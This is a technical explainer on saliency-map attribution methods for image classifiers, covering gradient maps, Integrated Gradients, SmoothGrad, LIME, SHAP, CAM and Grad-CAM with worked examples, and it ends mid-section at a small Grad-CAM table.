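# Saliency maps for image classifiers and how to combine them across models

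## What a saliency map shows

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each pixel or region matters to the output of a trained image classifier. It usually appears as a heatmap laid over the image, with warm colours on the parts that matter most. Any procedure that assigns such scores to the parts of an input is called an attribution method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the version that most later ones are based on. Each map describes only one model, and models with about the same accuracy can give different maps for the same photograph. Some researchers therefore combine the maps from a set of models, called a committee, into one consensus map.

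The term has an older use in vision research, where a saliency map predicts which parts of a picture people will look at. Researchers check those predictions against eye-tracking recordings. A classifier's saliency map may correctly highlight a corner that no person would look at, because it describes the classifier rather than human viewers.

### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns one number for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels supplies about 150,000 input values. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifier returns 1,000 numbers. These numbers are the logits. A final step called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

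P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

S_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Because of the division, the probability of each class depends on the logits of all the classes. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, so the probability of cat is 0.87. If a change to the image lowers the dog logit to 0 and leaves the others alone, the probability of cat rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit for this reason. A map of the probability can highlight parts of the image that only count against a rival class, so a reader needs to know whether a map describes the logit or the probability.

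Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across the image, and at each position a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. The grid of responses from one filter is its feature map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. The network shrinks each of the 96 feature maps to 55 by 55 cells by keeping only the largest response in every small neighbourhood. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of the layer before. The last convolutional layer ends in 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells, so each cell covers a large part of the photograph. Layer two responds to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer four responds to things like dog faces. One map in layer five responds to background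 grass in photographs whose foreground objects have little in common. The final layers combine these responses into logits.

The gradient of a logit is its rate of change with respect to each input value. If the gradient's entry for a pixel is 0.3, raising that pixel by 0.01 with the other pixels fixed raises the logit by about 0.003. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,000 entries in one backward pass through the network.

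Each saliency map is specific to one image and one class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of pixels from which a model can still recognise a given class. In a test photograph of an ice-cream sundae, the model recognised two classes with similar confidence. Two searches that differed only in the target class selected visibly different regions.

### Three meanings of "where the model focuses"

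*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, describes the purpose of saliency maps as answering "Where does the model look?" This question can mean at least three measurable things. Sensitivity is how much the logit would change if a part of the image changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the logit the part supplies compared with a baseline. The baseline is a reference input, such as a black or blurred image, that stands for absent information. Necessity is how much removing the part lowers the logit.

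A toy cat classifier shows how far these can come apart. Its logit depends on how clearly four parts of a cat appear, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible):

S = 6 × min(1, left ear + right ear) + 2 × snout + 10 × whiskers

The photograph shows both ears and the snout clearly, with a value of 1 each, and the whiskers faintly, with a value of 0.1. The logit is therefore 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. It would be 0 if every part were absent.

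| Part | Strength in the photograph | Sensitivity | Contribution | Necessity (removed alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Right ear | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Snout | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whiskers | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Each measure ranks a different part highest. The whiskers have the highest sensitivity, because sharpening them a little would raise the logit quickly, but they supply only 1 of the 9 points. The ears together supply 6 points but score zero on the other two measures, because one ear is enough to reach the cap. Removing the snout lowers the logit most, because no other part can compensate for it.

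A plain gradient map measures sensitivity. It shows which pixels to change to make the image look more or less like the predicted class to the system (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2017), but it does not explain the score the image got. The ears illustrate a failure that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Where a function has risen and then gone flat, the gradient is zero even though the input caused the rise. Contribution scores avoid this by comparing the image with a baseline. They usually satisfy a rule called completeness, which means they add up to the difference between the two logits (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 in the table). In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues call sensitivity measures local and contribution measures global. They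 recommend local measures for working out how to alter an input and global measures for explaining a prediction.

How necessary a part is depends on which other parts are removed with it. Removing either ear alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 6, more than removing any other part does. Ancona and colleagues saw something similar in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They compared deleting pixels in the order given by one-at-a-time removal with deleting them in the order given by a contribution method. The first order changed the output faster initially, but after about 20 pixels the second had changed it more. They also proved that, for the five methods they compared, the scores can match the effect of removing every possible group of pixels only if the model behaves linearly, since one number per pixel can't record how pixels interact.

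Suppose the toy classifier instead requires both ears, with min(left ear, right ear) replacing the capped sum. An even split still gives each ear a contribution of 3, but removing either one now lowers the output by 6 instead of 0. The contribution map is identical, although the model's behaviour is nearly the opposite. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial data built from such AND and OR rules, where the relevant inputs are known. Every method they analysed missed some of the needed information in at least one scenario, and they argue for scoring pairs of inputs as well as single ones.

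A part of an image is sufficient, as opposed to necessary, if it is enough on its own to produce the class. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, searched for minimal sufficient sets of pixels and found that adding more pixels from the same image can change the class. In one photograph, which the network ResNet50 classifies as a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough to produce that answer. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the answer to "eft", a young newt.

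Removal and contribution both require choosing what stands in for a missing pixel, because a network cannot skip one. The choice has large effects. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ten images with their supposedly unneeded pixels hidden kept a mean class probability of 0.68 when those pixels were replaced with grey and 0.93 when they were blurred. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they ask authors to report these alongside the heatmap.

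### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Three widely used methods work by running the classifier on altered images and need no gradients. Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball", the other object in the picture. The resulting map shows how necessary each patch is when it alone is covered. The map also depends on the patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches brought out the main subject.

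LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the linear model becomes its score. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. LIME can find only what superpixels can express. The paper's example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no patch is responsible. The segmentation also affects the scores, since it determines which pixels must share one.

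*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which borrows a rule for dividing winnings among the players of a cooperative game. The rule starts with every part absent, puts the parts back one at a time, and records how much each raises the output. A part's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. In the toy classifier, whichever ear is put back first adds 6 and the other adds nothing, so each ear scores 3. Lundberg and Lee show that only this rule satisfies three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part adds at least as much in every combination. An exact calculation needs every combination of parts, which means about 10^15 altered images for 50 superpixels. Kernel SHAP, their practical version, fits a linear model to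 a sample of combinations, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the fit estimates the Shapley values.

### What people use maps for

The best-known use of saliency maps is to catch a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to use one. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the same people saw LIME maps, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is an easy cue for a person to name, so the experiment probably makes the method look better than it is.

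Doctors and developers also use maps to check a diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues describe work on glaucoma in which the highlighted regions of retinal photographs differed significantly from those that eye specialists had marked. In such cases, the classifier may rely on something the specialists did not mark, or the map may misrepresent what the classifier relies on. Localisation is how well a map overlaps with human markings, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the output depends on. A map can do well on one and badly on the other. Even a faithful map shows only which regions matter, so a bright patch on a bird's head does not reveal whether the model responds to a beak or to a light area.

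Localisation is useful in itself when nobody has outlined the objects in the training images. Simonyan and colleagues turned the saliency maps of a network trained only on image labels into bounding boxes and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They used colour to extend each highlighted region across the object, because a map may cover only the object's most distinctive part. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which learned from location labels. Their own fully supervised entry had an error rate of 50.0% the year before.

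### What one model uses and what models can use

People who look for shortcuts or check a diagnosis want to know what one particular model uses. Other people use the model as an instrument to study the image or the thing it depicts, so they want to know what models of this kind can use in the image.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the two questions can call for different scores. Their first case is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant needs to know what this bank's model responds to, and a feature the model ignores should score zero. Their second case is a search for the genes that govern how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. They took real gene measurements and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Scores that spread credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than scores that credited only the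 genes the model used. The biologist has no stake in the particular model, since many others might fit the data equally well. (Even then the scores identify informative genes. Whether a gene causes the response takes an experiment to settle.)

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici measured how much models that predict well can differ, by computing the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all such models of a given class. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021), Li, Xiong and colleagues compared the saliency maps of more than 80 networks. Networks that correctly classified the same photograph relied on different features, though most shared some.

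Suppose one cat classifier uses only the ears and another only the snout, and both are always right. A correct saliency map for each classifier highlights only the part it uses. The average of the two maps highlights both parts, so it describes neither classifier, but it shows that both parts carry information about the class. A single map is therefore mainly useful for finding what one model uses, while a consensus map, which combines the maps of several models, is mainly useful for finding what models can use. The consensus map is limited to what those models have learned. It gives no score to an informative feature that none of them uses, and a high score to a shortcut that they all use, such as hospital markers on X-rays, which pneumonia classifiers may use.

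## Computing a map from the gradient at the pixels

The simplest saliency map needs only one backward pass through a trained network. It measures sensitivity, so it assigns zero to parts like the ears in the toy cat classifier example. It also tends to look noisy. Most of the other methods in this section change the calculation to fix one of these problems, and each has its own settings that affect the map.

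### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, in which the score of class c is

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written out as a list of pixel values, w holds one weight per value, and b is a constant. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the logit:

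w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Making the map takes five steps.

1. Choose the class. This is usually the one the network predicted.
2. Choose the output to differentiate, either the logit of that class or its probability.
3. Run the image forward through the network, then run one backward pass from the chosen output to the pixels. Each pixel of a colour image now has three gradients, for red, green and blue.
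4. Reduce the three to one score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where i and j are the pixel's row and column and k is the colour channel.
5. Scale the scores for display, for example by dividing them all by the largest.

The fourth step takes the largest absolute value across the color channels, which can differ substantially from their sum. A pixel with red, green and blue gradients of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.3 by this rule, but adding the channels gives 0.1 because red and green cancel. The largest absolute value suits a sensitivity map, since the pixel does affect the logit. For contribution scores, adding is more suitable because their total has a meaning.

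Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed in *SmoothGrad* that some pixels have far higher gradients than the average, which can make the map almost entirely black after the last step, scaling. They recommend capping the scores at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives the top 500 or so pixels the same colour. Scaling also gives every map a brightest patch, however small the gradients were, so brightness is not comparable between maps.

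### Logit or probability

A map of the probability is a mixture of logit maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation for any pixel value x:

∂P_c/∂x = P_c × (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k × ∂S_k/∂x)

In the earlier example, the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The map of the cat probability is 0.115 times the cat logit's map, minus 0.102 times the dog's, minus 0.014 times the fox's. If the photograph also contains a dog, the dog can appear almost as strongly as the cat, with the opposite sign. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the dog can appear bright in the finished map for "cat".

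Confident predictions cause a different problem. If the cat logit rises from 5 to 15, the probability reaches 0.99999 and the factor on the cat's map falls from 0.115 to 0.000007. The gradients nearly vanish, and scaling for display then magnifies whatever is left.

A logit map avoids both faults, but it ignores the logits of rival classes, so it can highlight a region that raises a rival's logit even more. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes this fault in maps built from feature maps. Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, partly because training acts on probabilities and because a network can add the same amount to every logit without changing the probabilities, which makes logit gradients somewhat arbitrary. They make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the network is confident.

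One experiment favours computing maps from the logit rather than the probability. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to give a fixed wrong answer whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so a good map of that answer should highlight the pattern. On three image collections, logit maps generally covered more of the pattern than probability maps did, both for gradient methods and for Integrated Gradients and its relatives (discussed below). The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. This result counts against Lerma and Lucas's advice to use the probability with Integrated Gradients.

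The logit is therefore the better default. To explain why a network preferred one class to another, a natural choice is to take the gradient of the difference between their logits. Yang and colleagues tried a similar output that contrasts a class with competing classes. It worked about as well as the logit for Integrated Gradients and related methods, but worse for plain gradients.

### Signed or absolute values

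A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a negative one means that darkening it would. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a dark ball on a bright background tends to produce negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, yet both are evidence for "ball". They found that taking absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so the sign is informative there and worth keeping.

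The results on planted patterns support taking absolute values. All three gradient methods that Yang and colleagues tested did better with absolute values on every collection. Showing only positive gradients can leave out the dark parts of an object.

The sign of a contribution score shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the output compared with the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows the scores for a retinal photograph given to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, with positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The lesions have positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside, which suggests that the network responds to the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown each lesion as a single bright spot.

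### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Most of these networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A single ReLU is enough to show how a gradient can miss the cause of an output. Consider

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A function of a single input x might rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stay at 1 from then on. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, even though x caused the entire rise in the output. This flattening is called saturation. Because of it, a gradient map of a photograph can show the most decisive part of an object as dark and less relevant regions, where the function is still steep, as bright.

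Integrated Gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, averages the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the image. The score of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the chosen output, x the image and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input fades from the baseline into the image along a straight line. The integral is the average gradient on the way, and the factor in front is the distance that the input travels. For f, the route from 0 to 2 has a gradient of 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full rise of the function.

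The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to F(x) − F(x′). Each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient times the input's movement, and these changes add up to the total. Completeness is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it does not show that the scores fall on the right pixels, because dividing the total equally among all the pixels would also satisfy it.

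The function f = x₁ × x₂ shows how three of the methods differ. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, its value is 6.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the gradient ranks the smaller input higher because the effect of changing x₁ is proportional to x₂. Gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value, assigns the full product to each input and so counts it twice. With Integrated Gradients, the gradient for x₁ grows from 0 to 3 along the path from (0, 0), so its average of 1.5 times the distance of 2 gives 3. The same calculation for x₂ gives 3.

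Gradient times input gives exact contributions for a linear model and needs almost no computation beyond the plain gradient. Its maps also look sharper, but the sharpness can come from the photograph. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, describe the multiplying image as a smoothing filter that is independent of the model. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black and white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the pixel values when the baseline is black, so a crisp outline in either map is weak evidence that the network uses the outline.

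Methods that satisfy completeness can also assign different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients from zero gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input at every point on the route. The Shapley value gives each input one half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls preferring one to the other "somewhat subjective". Any route from the baseline to the image that satisfies mild conditions yields complete scores, and the paper justifies the straight line as the simplest route and as one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and it gives four other sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

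### Choosing the baseline and the number of steps

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal. A black image or an image of random noise usually qualifies, although black may give cleaner edges. A low score alone is not enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have a zero score for "elephant", but a map computed from that baseline would partly describe the microscope.

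With a black baseline, black pixels cannot receive any score because they do not change along the route. If a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map has a dark hole where the ball is. Gradient times input has the same fault wherever the input value is zero. For a network like that of Simonyan and colleagues, whose training images had their mean subtracted, a zero input stands for the average training image rather than black. A user who sees a suspicious hole can repeat the calculation with a different baseline and check whether the hole moves.

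*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found that the choice of baseline can considerably change the interpretation of an Integrated Gradients map. Expected Gradients averages over many training images instead of relying on one baseline. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background.

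In practice a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1…m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i

Each point requires one backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if their total is far from that difference, the map needs more steps. In the product example, 20 steps give 3.15 for each input and a total of 6.3, which is 5% too high. With 300 steps, the total is 6.02.

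### Newer paths

Another weakness of the straight line from black is that most points on it are dim images unlike anything in the training data. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) measured where along the path several methods accumulate their scores, averaged over 100 images. Integrated Gradients accumulated most of its total early, when the input was still far from the photograph. Expected Gradients accumulated its total almost evenly, and the paper's own method accumulated most of its total near the end.

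Other researchers have replaced the straight-line path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) brings in the least important pixels first, and in one example its map had less noise outside a flower pot than the straight-line map. Blur-IG goes from a blurred image to a sharp one. In the 2026 comparison, Blur-IG did best on tests that insert or delete the highest-scoring pixels and track the output, while another path method, IDG, localised objects best in a ResNet-50 network. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the dominant structures of the image before the fine detail. It produced less noisy maps and better scores than existing path methods across several image benchmarks, with almost no extra computation. The ranking evidently depends on the test, so none of these paths is a clear replacement for the straight line.

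Some recent work keeps the straight line and changes the weights along it. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average over baselines drawn from the line itself, which gives more weight to gradients near the image. They prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance caused by gradient noise to a third. They also show that a regular sum can replace random sampling, so that halving the error takes about twice as many steps instead of four times as many. The lower variance is less useful than it sounds, because the weights also shrink the scores. Where the gradient is constant along the line, the scores fall by half, and the noise is about 15% larger relative to them than before. Completeness also fails, as in the product example, where the scores are (2, 2) and add up to 4.

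A related problem is that invisible changes to an image can alter its map drastically while the prediction stays the same. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) addresses this with weights that damp irregular gradients along the route. This reduces one source of variation, but the user has to choose a temperature, which controls the trade-off between stability and gradient information.

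### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues traced the visual noise in gradient maps to gradients that fluctuate with tiny changes in the image. They moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with so little noise added that a person could not see the difference. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed sharply. The gradient at one exact image may therefore describe nearby images poorly.

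SmoothGrad replaces it with an average over noisy copies of the image:

SG_c(x) = (1/n) × Σ_{s=1…n} M_c(x + ε_s)

M_c is the gradient map, n is the number of copies, and each ε_s is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The formula averages the signed gradients, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in one copy and −1 in another, the average is 0, whereas taking absolute values before averaging would give 1.

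The recommended noise level is 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or a standard deviation of about 25 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. Too little noise leaves the speckle in place, and too much obscures the structure of the object. The best level varies from image to image. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 images by eye and judged the maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, with the largest improvement for objects on a uniform background. This shows that the maps are easier to read, but not whether they are more faithful.

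Researchers have not settled whether the static that SmoothGrad removes is meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the matter uncertain. Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary networks with versions trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image, and found that the plain gradients of the robust networks showed the outlines of objects without any smoothing. They used the same formula for both, so the static reflects how the ordinary network's logit actually varies from pixel to pixel. SmoothGrad hides this variation and describes the wider neighbourhood instead.

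Averaging can also add noise to the map. When noise is added to a white or black pixel, the pixel has an even chance of leaving the valid range, and the network then responds to a value that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a second source of noise, puts its share as high as 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to the valid range to reduce it. A simpler precaution is to check that the network still predicts the same class for the noisy copies, since otherwise the average describes its behaviour on images it does not recognise.

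The same averaging works with other gradient methods. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made Integrated Gradients maps more coherent too. Training a network on noisy images also reduces the noise in its maps, but it changes the model, so the maps no longer describe the original one.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two older methods change the backward pass itself. In an ordinary backward pass, a signal travels back from the output, and a ReLU blocks it if the ReLU's input was negative on the way forward. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used to show what excites individual feature maps, ignores the forward input and blocks negative backward signals instead. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation, which applies both rules. Four ReLUs with different inputs show the effect:

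| Forward input | Backward signal arriving | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to reconstruct the pattern that activates a chosen unit, so they had reason to discard signals from neurons that reduce its activation. Deconvolution needs a record of which position had the largest response in each pooling layer, and it failed completely on their network without one. Guided backpropagation worked without this record and produced sharper pictures.

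Neither result is a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues point out, so a pixel's score can no longer be used to predict how the logit changes when that pixel changes. In the third row of the table, the ordinary gradient is negative, meaning that raising the unit's value would lower the output, but both modified rules replace it with zero. Saturation also remains a problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives examples in which both methods assign zero to an input that changed the output.

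In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but tended to fail on uniform backgrounds. It was also the worst at separating two objects in one photograph, which they tested by scaling the maps for both classes to the same range and subtracting one from the other. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical, they probably outline everything in the scene. Guided backpropagation's maps also change little when random weights replace the trained ones, so its sharpness is a poor reason to choose it for explaining a class score.

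Implementations of guided backpropagation can differ in which ReLUs they apply the modified rule to. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested versions that change only the ReLUs in convolutional layers and versions that change every ReLU in the network, so the name "guided backpropagation" alone does not fully specify how a map was computed.

### How much the settings change the map

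Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of such settings on maps for 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They used two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, and chose photographs that all four classified correctly. For each method, they changed one setting and compared the new maps with a reference map using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images.

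| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 copies against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch of 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patch of 29 pixels against 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME: different random seeds | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The SmoothGrad row shows that the scores of individual pixels keep changing after 50 copies, though further copies may make little visible difference. The usual advice that 50 copies are enough may therefore not hold for anyone who compares maps numerically. Changing the noise level from 20% to 10% or 30% also had a large effect, altering the maps of ordinary networks much more than those of robust ones.

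LIME's random seed only determines which superpixels are greyed out in each trial, so a difference between the maps from two seeds contains no information about the network. For occlusion, the right patch size depends on the size of the object. When Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background, patches of up to 29 pixels gave an empty map, because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the score. With a ball 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area extend well beyond the ball.

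Robust networks gave steadier maps in most rows, but the robust ResNet-50 classified only 56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy to get steadier maps.

Small changes in a map can still affect conclusions drawn from it. Changing the occlusion patch by one pixel left the maps of the ordinary networks looking almost the same, but the localisation error for a single image varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with an average error of 0.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.46 for ResNet-50. Averages over a dataset hide this variation because the errors of individual images move in different directions. A method's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much a single map depends on its settings.

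Smoothing can also make the maps of different models look alike. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of its robust version. As the number of noisy copies increased, the similarity rose to as much as 1.4 times its starting value, although neither network had changed. Guided backpropagation also raised the average similarity, from 0.24 to 0.38. The maps of two models can therefore agree partly because of the attribution method, and comparing the models' plain gradients gives some indication of how much.

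## Computing a map from a network's last convolutional layer

Class activation maps avoid most of the speckle of pixel gradients by stopping at the network's last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues argue in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that this layer offers the best compromise between semantic content and spatial detail. Its feature maps respond to things like object parts, and the fully connected layers that often follow it discard the spatial arrangement. A class activation map is the sum of these feature maps, each weighted by its relevance to one class. The result is a small grid, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the weights.

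### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the original method, usually called CAM. It works for networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer to a single number, a step called global average pooling, and then compute the logits from these averages with one linear layer. If A^k_ij is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z is the number of cells and w_k^c is the linear layer's weight from feature map k to class c, the logit is

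S_c = Σ_k w_k^c × (1/Z) × Σ_ij A^k_ij

This leaves out the constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

S_c = (1/Z) × Σ_ij M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c × A^k_ij

M_c is the class activation map. Its average over all cells is exactly the logit, so it divides the whole logit among the cells. It measures contribution, as defined earlier, relative to a baseline where the last convolutional layer outputs all zeros. Computing it takes one forward pass and no gradients.

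CAM requires a network to end in pooling followed by a single linear layer, but many networks lack this ending. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGGnet with it and then retrain. The share of ImageNet images misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%. Many later networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, already end this way, so CAM works on them unchanged.

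### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction by taking the weights from the gradient instead of the linear layer. Grad-CAM takes five steps.

1. Run the image forward and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run a backward pass from the logit of the chosen class to that layer. Every cell of every feature map now has a gradient, ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.
3. Average the gradient over each feature map to get its weight: α_k^c = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.
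4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and set negative values to zero: L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c × A^k).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and scale it for display.

Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, so it takes less compute than calculating a gradient for the pixels. The method requires no retraining and works on any convolutional network with a differentiable output.

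On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant and the ReLU. Differentiating the first formula for S_c shows that the gradient is w_k^c/Z in every cell of feature map k. The average of Z identical values is the same value, so α_k^c = w_k^c/Z and

L_c = ReLU(M_c)/Z

Scaling for display removes the factor 1/Z. The only visible difference is that Grad-CAM blanks the cells that count against the class.

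### What averaging the gradient hides

In other networks the gradient can vary from cell to cell. If the network feeds every cell of the last convolutional layer into a linear layer without pooling, each cell has its own weight, so the same feature can raise the class score in one corner and lower it in another. A layer with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells shows what averaging the gradient does in this case.

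| | Values | Gradient | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | [[4, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] | 0.5 |
| Feature map 2 | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] | [[−2, −2], [−2, 2]] | −1 |

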